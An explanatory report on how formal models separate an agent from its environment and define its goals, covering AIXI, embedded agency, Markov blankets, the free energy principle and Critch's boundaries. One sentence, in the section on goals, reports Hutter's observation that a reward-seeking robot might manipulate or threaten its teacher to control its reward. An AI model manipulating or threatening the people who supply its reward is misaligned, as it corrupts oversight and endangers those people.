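# How to separate an agent from its environment, and how to define its goals, in abstract models of physical systems

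## What formal models of agents take for granted

In economics, decision theory and artificial intelligence, an *agent* is a system that someone describes as choosing actions based on what it observes, in pursuit of a goal. The *environment* is everything else in the model. Textbook models specify both from the start and state the goal as a quantity to maximize. A physical description of a bacterium contains only molecules, positions and reaction rates. It doesn't identify an agent, an environment or a goal, and neither does a list of trades on an exchange or the table of weights inside a trained neural network.

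Researchers in AI theory, biology and causal modelling have made scattered attempts to derive the textbook picture of an agent from raw physical descriptions, by defining mathematically which part of a system is the agent, where it ends, and what its goals are. A *Cartesian boundary*, named after Descartes's split between mind and matter, is a sharp division between agent and environment that only defined observations and actions cross. An *embedded agent* is part of the world it models and acts on. All known agents are embedded, but most of the settled mathematics is about agents with a Cartesian boundary.

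### The observation–action loop

The standard model of an agent comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. At each step, the agent receives an observation and uses a rule called its *policy* to choose an action. The environment then returns the next observation and a number called the *reward*.

The usual formal version is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has a set $S$ of world states, a set $A$ of actions and a set $O$ of observations. A transition rule $P(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability that the world moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$, an observation rule $P(o \mid s)$ gives the probability of seeing $o$ in state $s$, and a reward rule $r(s,a)$ attaches a number to each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. "Partially observable"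 means that the agent gets $o$ and never $s$ itself. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, describe the agent's side of the loop as three components: sensors that register an observation, a policy that maps it to an action, and actuators that carry the action out. The task is to find the policy with the largest expected return,

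$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,t-1} r_t\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

In a simple model of a thermostat, the room is equally likely to be cold or warm, the thermometer is right nine times in ten, and the controller can switch a heater on or off. The reward is 1 for each warm minute, minus a small penalty for fuel. When the thermometer reads "cold", Bayes' rule raises the probability of a cold room from 0.5 to 0.9, and a sensible policy turns the heater on. The modeller chose every part of this model. They could have counted the thermometer as part of the controller, or rewarded each cold minute instead and called the device faulty, and the wiring would be the same.

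Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that the field has standard mathematical models of an environment, the POMDP and its relatives, but no standard model of an agent. Particular learning algorithms are examples of what might go on inside an agent, but they don't define one. In the formalism, the agent is whatever serves as the policy.

### AIXI

The most extreme inhabitant of that slot is AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. In its simplest form, as Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes it, the agent chooses its action at step $k$ of a life of $m$ steps by

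$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\!\!\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}\!\!2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a computer program that might be the environment, and $U$ is a universal computer that runs $q$ on the agent's actions. The last sum includes only programs whose output matches the observations and rewards in the history. A program $\ell(q)$ bits long gets weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so a 10-bit program starts out 1,024 times as probable as a 20-bit one. The alternating maxima and sums represent planning up to step $m$. Each maximum selects the best action, and each sum averages over the observations and rewards that could follow.

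According to Hutter, no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. But Hutter's founding paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, names uncomputability as the model's major drawback. At best, a program can print successive guesses that eventually settle on AIXI's choice, with no general way to tell when they have settled. So AIXI can learn any computable environment but cannot be part of one, because AIXI itself is uncomputable.

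### Where the assumptions fail

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game that he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, so the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about his own brain. AIXI models an agent like Alexei. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same stuff as everything around her.

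The assumption that channels are fixed is the easiest to undermine. If the world contains a second copy of Emmy, with the same code and the same experiences, the two will act alike, and whether her decision controls one body or both depends on what we count as part of her. An agent's body can also change. Christov-Moore and colleagues treat sensors, policy and actuators as part of the environment's state, so they can model an agent that must find some resource to keep its eyesight, or one that loses a limb and the actions that required it.

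The boundary between agent and environment is ambiguous even in ordinary software. Programs that learn to play Atari games usually shrink the screen image before processing it, and this step can be counted as part of the game or part of the player. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, shows that this choice changes quantities that theorists treat as well defined. His smallest example has two equally likely situations and a single available action, which gives a reward of 1 in situation A and 0 in situation B. The learner cannot tell the situations apart and predicts 0.5 for both. If merging the two situations counts as part of the environment, there is only one situation, with an average reward of 0.5, and the prediction is exactly right. If it counts as part of the learner, the prediction is wrong in both situations. A standard performance guarantee comes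 out at 0.5 under one choice of boundary and −0.5 under the other, although the learner behaves identically. Jiang restates the theory so that it never refers to the states on their own, which preserves the guarantee but leaves the position of the boundary up to the modeller.

The assumption that the agent stands outside its world causes a more serious problem. To maximise, an agent needs a function from actions to outcomes. An agent inside the world doesn't have one, because which action it takes is one more fact about that world. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that cares only about money may take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. Suppose the agent knows its own program well enough to know that it will take the five. The probability of taking the ten is then zero, so the expected payoff given that it takes the ten is 0/0, which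 is undefined.

Replacing probability with logic does not help. Suppose the agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get $x$, and if I take the ten I get $y$". If it finds one with $x$ greater than $y$, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten. One such statement is "if I take the five I get five, and if I take the ten I get nothing". If a proof of this statement existed, the agent would find it and take the five. The statement would then be true, because the five does pay five and an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true in logic. So the agent can prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, any statement with this property is provable. Given enough time to search, the agent therefore finds the proof and takes the five.

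Occasional random actions let the agent learn what the ten is worth, but they fail in other cases. A would-be security guard who steals once at random learns the consequences of an unpredictable theft, which may be minor. An employer who can judge character will respond quite differently to a settled policy of stealing. *Embedded Agency* explains that the problem looks trivial from outside because anyone who can ask which agent would do well in it has already cut an agent-shaped hole in the universe, "which is most of the work".

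An agent inside the world also cannot hold a complete model of that world, because the model would have to include the agent and the model itself. Many of the guarantees for Bayesian learning then no longer apply, because they require the learner to give the true world some probability from the start, a condition called *realizability*. *Embedded Agency* notes that without realizability, the learner's beliefs can oscillate forever and its estimates of hidden quantities may be bad, even while its predictions stay reasonably good.

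Formal models also take the agent's goal as given. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) treats the utility function, which assigns a number to each possible history of the world, as external to both agent and environment and as part of the designer's problem. The agent may contain a representation of this function but doesn't have to. In AIXI, the goal is supplied as a stream of rewards. Hutter imagines a robot whose reward combines its battery level with marks from a teacher, and he lists manipulating or threatening the teacher among the things it might do. One would expect this when the reward channel is part of the environment that the agent can act on.

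A further assumption is the *reward hypothesis*, which says that any goal amounts to maximising a sum of rewards. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explicitly assumes it. According to Abel and colleagues, it holds only for preferences that satisfy five axioms, one of which requires that the agent can compare any two outcomes. A bacterium has no designer who could be asked whether its preferences satisfy them.

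### Putting the agent back into the world

One response is to keep AIXI but include the agent itself in what it must predict. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies the most direct version, called *joint AIXI*. It applies the universal distribution, which favours sequences that short programs can produce, to the whole interleaved history $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$, where each percept $e$ consists of an observation and a reward. Joint AIXI therefore predicts its own actions by the same rules as everything else. Theorists had generally assumed, without proof, that this approach fails.

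The proof uses a very simple environment that copies the agent's last action back as the percept, $e_t = a_t$. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the correct percept sequence converges to zero, whereas the probability that ordinary AIXI assigns never falls below a fixed positive number. This happens because joint AIXI weights hypotheses by how well they predict the *actions*, so certain action sequences can repeatedly increase the weight of wrong hypotheses.

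In the proof, an adversary picks the actions. Joint AIXI's own policy may never produce such a sequence, so it is still an open question how the agent would do when it chooses its own actions. The universal distribution's probabilities for the next symbol add up to less than one, because some programs stop producing output. Rescaling them to add up to one partly solves the problem, since the beliefs then learn every deterministic computable world, even when an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter think a similar result is unlikely for worlds that involve chance, but they leave the question open.

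*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) defines agents whose hypotheses are whole "universes", each describing the agent together with its surroundings. It secures realizability with reflective oracles, which let programs answer questions about programs of their own kind. Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about similar agents, so it cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, where classical game theory prescribes defection. This is progress on how an embedded agent could reason, but the model still assumes that the history is already sorted into actions and percepts and that the rewards are given.

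Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, start with the environment and define the agent as part of it. Their environment is a universal computer that works by local rules, such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on itself and its eight neighbours. An agent is an automaton running on a finite patch of cells, with designated cells for input, output and internal state. They prove that if everything that can influence the internal cells over some number of steps lies in the input cells, the rest of the grid acts as a POMDP and the automaton as a policy with memory, as in the familiar agent–environment loop. They also prove that the automaton cannot produce some input–output sequences because its patch of cells is finite.

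So the loop can accurately describe a piece of physics, under a stated condition, but the theorem applies only after someone has picked out the right cells. In the Game of Life, "everything that can influence the inside" generally means the entire ring of cells around it, so a pattern that drifts in and destroys the automaton counts as an observation.

### Wentworth's two questions

John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agency, lists problems that he thinks nobody yet knows how to frame in *The Plan*, an essay on his research priorities. One of them is: "Given some physical system, identify any agents in it, and what they're optimizing for."

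Wentworth's post *Embedded Agency: Not Just an AI Problem* poses three problems. In the first, biologists have a complete physical model of an *E. coli* bacterium that predicts every experiment. They already describe the cell as taking in information and making decisions that roughly maximise its fitness, so it should be possible to compute its picture of the world and its utility function from the physics. But which equations would one solve? A computational biology professor whom Wentworth had worked with replied that this sounded like the entire problem of biology. The second problem is to work out, from all the prices and transactions in a wide range of markets, what the markets implicitly believe about how the economy works and what the people trading in them want. The third is to recover the probabilities and concepts a trained neural network works with, given all its parameters.

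One commenter objected that "approximately" is used too loosely here, since nobody should describe what a single neuron does as Bayesian reasoning, even roughly. Wentworth replied that sceptics treat the system as a black box. Many goals may fit its behaviour, but someone who can inspect the mechanism can check what the system computes, including what it would do in situations that never arise. He makes the same point about inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a reward from observed behaviour. The reply is fair, but it depends on having a rule for recognising which of the molecules or weights represent what the system is supposed to want. The exchange produced no such rule, though Wentworth expects one to come out of a theory of abstraction.

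### The tools

The attempts in the following sections share a few tools from probability theory, all of which the thermostat can illustrate. Let $X$ be the room's temperature (cold or warm, with equal probability), $Y$ the thermometer reading (correct nine times in ten) and $Z$ the heater's state (on or off). Nine times in ten, the heater is on when the reading is cold and off when it is warm; otherwise it does the opposite.

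*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits: $H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$. It is 1 bit for the evenly balanced room, the same as for a fair coin toss, and 0.47 bits for a room that is cold with probability 0.9.

The *mutual information* between two variables, $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$, is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Knowing the reading reduces uncertainty about the room from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the reading carries 0.53 bits of information about the room. The heater carries only 0.32 bits because there is another unreliable link between it and the reading.

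Two variables are *conditionally independent* given a third if, once the third is known, learning one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. If we can't see the thermometer, a running heater is good evidence that the room is cold (probability 0.82). Once we see that the thermometer reads "cold", the probability is 0.9 whether or not the heater is running, so the reading *screens off* the heater from the room.

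Suppose someone expects the distribution $q$ when the truth is $p$. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, $D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$, is the average extra surprise this costs them. Expecting a cold room with probability 0.9 when the truth is even odds costs 0.74 bits. The opposite mistake costs 0.53, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. (That 0.53 is the same number as the thermometer's mutual information, and not by accident: mutual information is the average divergence between what one believes after a reading and what one believed before it.)

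A *causal graph* distinguishes cause from effect, which none of these quantities does. Its arrows show what would change if someone set a variable from outside. Here the graph is $X \to Y \to Z$. *Seeing* a reading of "cold" raises the probability that the room is cold to 0.9. *Forcing* that reading, by holding ice against the bulb, switches the heater on with probability 0.9 but leaves the probability that the room is currently cold at 0.5. The reversed graph $Z \to Y \to X$ fits the same table of probabilities, so we need an intervention or knowledge of the wiring to tell the two apart. Over time the heater also warms the room, which adds an arrow from $Z$ now to $X$ a minute later and creates a feedback loop.

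### Five tests for an answer

None of the works above gives criteria for a good answer to Wentworth's questions. The five tests below were devised for this report, and a reader may reasonably weigh them differently.

1. The answer should start from a description that mentions no agents. The Game of Life theorem fails here, since a person has to choose the input, output and internal cells before it applies.

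2. It should tolerate leaks and approximation. Heat and stray molecules cross every cell membrane, and a definition that demands perfect separation will find no agents at all, or only the universe as a whole.

3. It should exclude rocks and stars. A rock has a clear surface, and a star holds its size for billions of years. Anyone can write a utility function that gives 1 to whatever the rock does and 0 to everything else, so "it maximises something" is not enough. This test pulls against the demand for tolerance, because each loosening of a definition lets in more rocks.

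4. It should survive a change in the level of detail. A bacterium described atom by atom and the same bacterium described by chemical concentrations should come out as the same agent with the same goal. Jiang's example, in which merging two situations into one altered the numbers, shows how easily this goes wrong.

5. It should yield a goal that a second observer could recover. Two analysts with the same data, working apart, ought to agree on what the system is after, give or take harmless differences such as doubling every utility. If one of them reports a thermostat that wants a warm room and the other a faulty one that wants it cold, the method has not found a goal in the thermostat.

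## The boundary as a layer of variables that screens inside from outside

In the thermostat model, once we know the thermometer reading, we learn nothing more about the room by looking at the heater. Several attempts to find the boundary of an agent, such as a cell or an animal, generalise this fact. They look for a layer of variables, called a *Markov blanket*, such that once we know the layer's state, the inside carries no further information about the outside.

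### Pearl's definition

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term for Bayesian networks, diagrams whose arrows run from each variable to those that depend directly on it and never form a loop. Write $V$ for the variables inside, $B$ for the blanket and $E$ for everything else. Then $B$ is a blanket if

$$p(v,e\mid b)=p(v\mid b)\,p(e\mid b),$$

which is the same as $I(V;E\mid B)=0$. Usually one wants the smallest set with this property. In a Bayesian network we can read it off the arrows. According to *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey of methods for learning causal graphs from data, a variable's blanket contains its parents (the variables whose arrows point to it), its children (those its own arrows point to) and any other parents that those children have.

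Without the children's other parents, the blanket would not screen the inside from the outside. Suppose a heater and an open window both affect how warm a room is an hour later, and that people open the window without regard to the heater. Then knowing whether the window was open tells us nothing about whether the heater was running. But once we know that the room stayed warm, learning that the window was open makes it more likely that the heater was running. A blanket around the heater includes the later temperature, so it has to include the window too.

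### Friston's argument from blankets to inference

The neuroscientist Karl Friston uses Markov blankets in his *free energy principle*, which holds that any system that persists and has a Markov blanket behaves as if it were inferring the state of its surroundings. He divides the blanket into *sensory* and *active* states, which separate the system's internal states from the external ones. As *Knowing one's place* describes them, external states cause sensory states, which influence internal states but are not influenced by them. Internal states cause active states, which influence external states but are not influenced by them. The paper's example is the surface of a cell. For a bacterium, one might count the receptors as sensory and the motors that turn its flagella as active. This closely resembles the observation–action loop of reinforcement learning, except that the pattern of influences,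 rather than a modeller, is supposed to pick out the channels.

Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, gives what he calls a heuristic proof that a blanket leads to apparent inference. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, reconstruct the later, more formal versions. The argument below combines the two accounts.

1. Forces are short-range. Distant parts of a system do not act on each other directly, so a layer of intermediate variables lies between the inside and the outside.

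2. The system settles down. Noise pushes it about all the time, but in the long run it visits each region of its possible states with a stable frequency. *From cognitivism to autopoiesis* treats this as close to a definition of life, since to live is to keep revisiting certain characteristic states. The frequencies define a probability $p$, and the *surprise* of a state is $-\log p$, which is large for states the system seldom visits.

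3. In this long-run distribution, the inside and the outside are independent given the layer, which is therefore a Markov blanket.

4. For each blanket state $b$ there is a most likely inside and a most likely outside. If the two correspond one to one, we can read the most likely inside as an estimate of the outside.

5. The average drift of the system lowers a quantity called *variational free energy*,
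$$F(q,b)=-\log p(b)+D\big(q(e)\,\|\,p(e\mid b)\big),$$
where $q$ is the belief about the outside that we have read into the inside. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between that belief and the correct one. It is never negative, so $F$ is never smaller than the surprise. Statisticians minimise the same quantity when exact Bayesian inference is too hard.

6. So the internal states appear to update beliefs, and the active states appear to act in ways that keep the system within its usual range. Friston calls this *active inference*.

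The smallest useful example is a chain outside–blanket–inside of three variables, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Neighbours have a correlation of 0.8. The outside and the inside then have a correlation of $0.8\times0.8=0.64$, so each carries 0.38 bits of information about the other. Their *partial* correlation, the correlation that remains once we know the blanket, is

$$\frac{0.64-0.8\times 0.8}{\sqrt{(1-0.8^2)(1-0.8^2)}}=0.$$

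For normal distributions, a partial correlation of zero means conditional independence, so the middle variable is an exact blanket.

Suppose the blanket has the value 1. The most likely value of both the outside and the inside is then 0.8. If we read the inside as a belief centred on 0.8 (with the right spread, a variance of 0.36), the divergence term vanishes. A belief with the same spread centred on 0 would give a divergence of 1.3 bits. The inside "tracks" the outside only in this weak sense, because the actual inside scatters around 0.8 in a way that has nothing to do with what the outside is doing. The blanket is a better guide to the outside than the inside is. Aguilera and colleagues also show that the correspondence in step 4 doesn't depend on a blanket. In linear systems, many variables that screen nothing off provide such a correspondence just as well.

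### Is the blanket in the model or in the world?

Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), object to how the argument moves from statistics to biology. They distinguish *Pearl blankets*, which are features of a model that help with inference, from *Friston blankets*, which are supposed to be the actual boundaries of real things. A proof about one kind does not establish anything about the other. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the distinction and agree that the usefulness of a modelling device does not justify conclusions about what exists.

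Even for the same thermostat, the blanket depends on which variables we include in the model. If we leave out the thermometer, nothing separates the heater from the room. If we include both the thermometer and the voltage in the wire between it and the heater, there are two candidates for the blanket instead of one.

*The empire strikes back* (2021) replies that the two blankets are the same construct in different mathematical settings, static inference in Pearl's case and noisy dynamics in Friston's. It adds that one can treat the free energy principle purely as a modelling tool. That seems a fair defence of the principle, but it weakens the case for using it to discover agents in a physical description. With such a tool, we can find where a boundary is convenient for the variables we chose, but the modeller has already decided that those are the right variables.

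### Snapshots and histories

The mathematical objections concern the derivation itself. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found a gap between steps 1 and 3, which Aguilera and colleagues then explored in detail. Step 1 is about which variables act on which, while step 3 is about which variables are correlated in a snapshot taken at a random moment after the system has run for a long time. Small examples show that neither implies the other.

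For the first direction, let a blanket variable $b$ wander at random and push equally on the inside and the outside, which never touch each other:

$$\dot b=-b+\omega_b,\qquad \dot v=-v+b+\omega_v,\qquad \dot e=-e+b+\omega_e,$$

where the $\omega$'s are independent noise of equal strength. All influence passes through $b$, so by the standard of step 1 the separation is perfect. Yet in the long run $v$ and $e$ have a correlation of 0.33, and knowing $b$ only reduces it to 0.2. The reason is that $v$ and $e$ respond with a lag. They reflect where $b$ has been lately, and its present value is an imperfect guide to that. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) traces the mistake to Pearl's original setting, where diagrams have no loops and the rule about parents and children works. Early statements of the free energy principle carried that rule over to systems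 that run on through time, with feedback.

The other direction matters more for anyone looking for a boundary, because here the blanket is perfect and the separation is not. Friston's derivation splits the drift of a system into two parts,

$$f=(Q-\Gamma)\,\nabla(-\log p).$$

The part with $\Gamma$, the strength of the noise, pulls the system towards more likely states. The part with $Q$ circulates the system among equally likely states, as stirring moves coffee around a cup without making any part of the cup fuller. Because this circulation doesn't change the long-run distribution, many different dynamics produce the same distribution of snapshots.

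In the same Gaussian chain, with $\Gamma=1$ and no circulation directly between inside and outside, the inside's direct influence on the outside is the drift coefficient $Q_{EB}H_{BV}$, where $H$ is the inverse of the covariance matrix and $H_{BV}=-0.8/0.36\approx-2.22$. If we set $Q_{EB}=-0.45$, the inside influences the outside with strength 1 without going through the blanket. The correlations across snapshots are still 0.8, 0.8 and 0.64, and the partial correlation between inside and outside given the blanket is still exactly zero, so someone who had only snapshots would not detect this influence and would conclude that the boundary was intact.

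Deriving inference from a blanket requires that there be no circulation between the groups of variables, which excludes this example. To find out how many systems are left, Aguilera and colleagues studied linear systems with weak couplings, the simplest systems that can be out of equilibrium, as living things are. In these, an exact blanket appears only when particular terms happen to cancel, or in special layouts such as a ring in which each part acts only on the next. Removing the circulation as well requires each group to act on its neighbour just as the neighbour acts on it. Organisms don't interact with their surroundings in this symmetric way. They take in food and give out waste, and most of what they do depends on the difference between the two.

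The same paper criticizes step 5. That step concerns the average drift over all occasions when the blanket is in a given state, but what a particular organism does next depends on its history. In simulations, the path prescribed by the free energy gradient soon diverged from the system's actual path. With weak couplings, the two paths agree only if there is no noise and the agent senses its environment without affecting it.

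Friston's side conceded some points. As Aguilera and colleagues quote it, *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020) claims only that the interpretation as inference emerges "in expectation — or on average". Aguilera and colleagues compare this to evolution, where a population's behaviour may maximise fitness on average, but that tells us little about any one animal. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, grant that Aguilera and colleagues found a real ambiguity but accuse them of misreading how surprise and free energy relate. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, calls Aguilera and colleagues' derivations largely correct but not fatal to the principle, and conjectures that a version about whole paths through time would rescue it.

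The path version repairs the first example. If we know the entire history of $b$, not just its present value, then $v$ and $e$ are independent, because they are two separate systems under a known external force. Beck and Ramstead (2025) adopt this version in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*. They concede that systems whose wiring has a blanket don't generally have one in their long-run distribution, though they credit Heins and Da Costa's *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (2022) with helping to make explicit the conditions that guarantee one.

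Defining blankets over paths instead of snapshots replaces a definition that finds almost no boundaries with one that finds too many. A blanket over paths follows solely from which variables directly affect which, so when forces are short-range, every region has one, even a speck of dust. Beck and Ramstead acknowledge that every microscopic element has a blanket at every moment. In a row of cells where each acts on its neighbours, the blanket of one cell at one moment consists of a few nearby cells at that moment and the moments just before and after.

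*Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray--Scott Spots?* (2026) applies the snapshot condition to a more lifelike system, the Gray–Scott model, in which two chemicals react and diffuse and, under some settings, form spots that grow and divide. It takes the flow of chemicals across a spot's edge as the candidate blanket and finds that this flow fails to screen the interior from the exterior. This counts against one natural guess about where a spot ends, but not against blankets in general, since a thicker band around the spot does screen. The flow across an edge is also partly an effect of both sides, so conditioning on it can create a dependence, just as knowing that the room stayed warm linked the heater to the window. In addition, the simulation has no noise, whereas Friston's construction assumes some.

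### Critch's leaks

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, uses a weaker condition than an exact Markov blanket and checks it one time step at a time. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, he defines a living system as a part of the world with a boundary that approximately causally separates its interior, or *viscera*, from everything else. The boundary has an active part, which carries influence outward, and a passive part, which carries it inward. Together, the boundary and viscera must implement a decision-making process that perpetuates all of these properties, including this one. His examples of boundaries include a cell membrane, a fence around a yard and a national border.

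Critch writes the complete state of the world at time $t$ as viscera $V_t$, active boundary $A_t$, passive boundary $P_t$ and environment $E_t$. Two numbers measure how far the separation fails:

$$\text{Infil}=\operatorname*{Agg}_t\; I\big((V_{t+1},A_{t+1});\,E_t\mid V_t,A_t,P_t\big)$$

$$\text{Exfil}=\operatorname*{Agg}_t\; I\big((P_{t+1},E_{t+1});\,V_t\mid A_t,P_t,E_t\big)$$

*Infiltration* is the information that the present environment provides about the next state of the viscera and active boundary, beyond what the present viscera and boundary provide. *Exfiltration* is the same quantity in the other direction. "Agg" is some way of combining the values over time, such as the average or the maximum.

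Suppose that, once we know the present viscera and boundary, the environment and the next inner state still have a partial correlation of 0.3. If the variables have normal distributions, the leak is

$$-\tfrac12\log_2(1-0.3^2)\approx 0.07\text{ bits per step},$$

about an eighth of the information that the thermometer carries about the room. The choice of Agg matters. A membrane that leaks 0.07 bits at every step has the same average as one that is tight for 99 steps and lets in 7 bits on the hundredth, but their maxima differ a hundredfold. For an organism, the second kind of leak might be a puncture. Critch sets no threshold for how much leakage a boundary can bear.

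Checking step by step handles both awkward examples. Where a wandering variable pushes on both sides, the inside and the outside never affect each other directly, so both leaks are close to zero if the steps are short enough. With long steps, influence has time to cross the boundary within a single step and looks like a leak. In the stirred chain, the push from inside to outside shows up as exfiltration, although it can't be seen in any snapshot.

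The measure still depends on which histories we average over. If nothing pokes the cells during the period in question, a cell that can't be punctured gets the same score as one that could be but wasn't. To tell them apart, we would have to ask what would happen if someone poked them, which is a question about interventions rather than mutual information.

Critch makes the decision-making requirement precise with a *decision rule*, which predicts the next viscera and action from the present viscera and boundary, without using the state of the environment. If such a rule predicts perfectly, there can be no infiltration. If it keeps predicting well over some period, the boundary has stayed fairly intact throughout, and the system's own behaviour has not destroyed it. Unlike the free energy principle, this approach doesn't assume that organisms minimise anything. Critch thinks that many organisms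 settle for outcomes that are good enough, and that they are more likely to exist because they keep functioning as decision-makers than because they avoid surprise.

The definition also distinguishes crossing a boundary from violating it. When two paramecia open their membranes to exchange DNA, a lot of information crosses, but neither boundary is violated because each paramecium's decision rule produced the opening. Measuring only the amount of information that crosses would not distinguish this exchange from an infection.

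### Boundaries that move

Flames and living cells pose a further difficulty because the matter that makes them up keeps changing. Imagine a network with one node for each small region of water at each moment, and a bacterium that may swim left or right. Any set of nodes chosen in advance that surrounds the bacterium if it swims left will surround only water if it swims right. Critch's variables can in principle follow the bacterium, since "the contents of the cell, wherever it is" is a valid function of the state of the world. But his definition doesn't include a method for finding such functions.

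Much of the literature on the free energy principle requires a thing and its blanket to consist of the same elements over time. Beck and Ramstead point out that, when a flame burns down a fuse, this requirement wrongly excludes the flame, which passes from one piece of fuse to the next, and wrongly admits any stretch of fuse we mark off, burning or not. In their alternative, every element can change its role, and the best of the enormous number of possible blankets is the one that gives the most compact description of the whole system's behaviour.

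Their algorithm assumes that a few hidden large-scale variables for the outside, the blanket and the inside drive everything we can measure. The large-scale variables change linearly, with added noise. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), which applies the method to product design, sets out the structure compactly. In the notation used here, the matrix that takes the variables from one step to the next is

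$$\begin{pmatrix}A_{EE}&A_{EB}&0\\A_{BE}&A_{BB}&A_{BV}\\0&A_{VB}&A_{VV}\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two zeros prevent the outside and the inside from acting on each other directly. Each small element, such as a particle or a point on the fuse, is labeled outside, blanket or inside at each moment. The label determines which large-scale variable drives the element's measurements. Labels can change over time, but never directly between outside and inside.

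To fit the model, the algorithm starts with provisional labels and estimates the large-scale variables from them. It then uses those estimates to revise the labels, re-estimates the parameters and repeats. Beck and Ramstead ran each fit at least ten times and kept the run with the highest score on a standard measure that rewards accuracy and penalises complexity. They tried the method on four simulated systems.

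The first was Newton's cradle, five balls hanging in a row that pass a knock from one end to the other. An older method, which looks for a fixed blanket in the forces, always found a single object centred on the middle ball, however the balls were moving. The new method most often labelled the moving balls as the object and the nearly still ones as the environment. The boundary consisted of balls caught in the instant of collision, so it was usually empty. In the second most common solution, the still balls were the boundary, the ball swinging on one side was the object and the ball on the other side was the environment. Beck and Ramstead are pleased that both solutions match ways people see the cradle, but the result is worrying for anyone who wants two analysts with the same data to find the same agent.

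The burning fuse seemed the hardest case in theory, but it gave the best result. The algorithm received the temperature, fuel and oxidiser levels at 200 points along the fuse in 200 simulated burns. In its best-scoring solutions, it labelled the reaction zone as the object and the zone's front and back edges as the blanket, followed the flame along the fuse, and dropped the label when the flame went out. So a pattern can have a blanket even if the matter in it keeps changing, and critics who used flames as a counterexample were wrong about that. Some lower-scoring runs labelled the burnt part behind the flame as the object. Even in the good solutions, the environment variable tracked the flame's position while the internal variable tracked only the heat released, which is roughly the reverse of what should happen if internal variables are supposed to represent the surroundings.

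With the other two systems, it's less clear what the algorithm found. The Lorenz attractor is a single point that moves chaotically around two lobes. The algorithm labeled it "object" near the left lobe, "environment" near the right one and "boundary" in between. This divides the motion sensibly, but nothing in the system has an inside. In Particle Lenia, a simulation in which drifting particles gather into something like a cell with a nucleus and a membrane, Beck and Ramstead allowed for eleven objects and the algorithm used five: the initial disorder, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. A biologist would probably say one membrane had grown more complex, not that one object had replaced another.

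Beck and Ramstead admit that the fitted models are not useful for prediction. The linear dynamics treat every nonlinearity as noise, and without fresh data the labels soon become guesses. Beck and Ramstead also judge the divisions largely by whether they look sensible to people. That is reasonable for a first demonstration, but it helps little with a market or a neural network, where nobody knows what a sensible division looks like.

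### What a rock has too

Heat reaches the core of a boulder in the sun only through its outer layer, and the core's temperature rises and falls with that of the air. If the air is the outside, the outer layer the blanket and the core the inside, the Gaussian chain describes the boulder about as well as it describes a cell. On Friston's reading, the core has beliefs about the air's temperature. Proponents accept this kind of consequence. According to *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?*, the free energy principle explains why anything that physically exists looks as if it infers the properties of its environment.

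*The Markov blankets of life* responds by distinguishing mere active inference from adaptive active inference, and argues that only the adaptive kind enables a system to organise itself autonomously. That may well be right, but then something other than the blanket makes the difference. Critch's decision-making requirement is weaker than it looks. A rule that predicts the future state of the boulder's core from the present state of its core and surface will be accurate for centuries, and nothing the boulder does will destroy its own boundary. Critch specifies only a decision rule's inputs and outputs, so the boulder qualifies. To exclude it, we would need an independent account of what makes a rule a decision rule.

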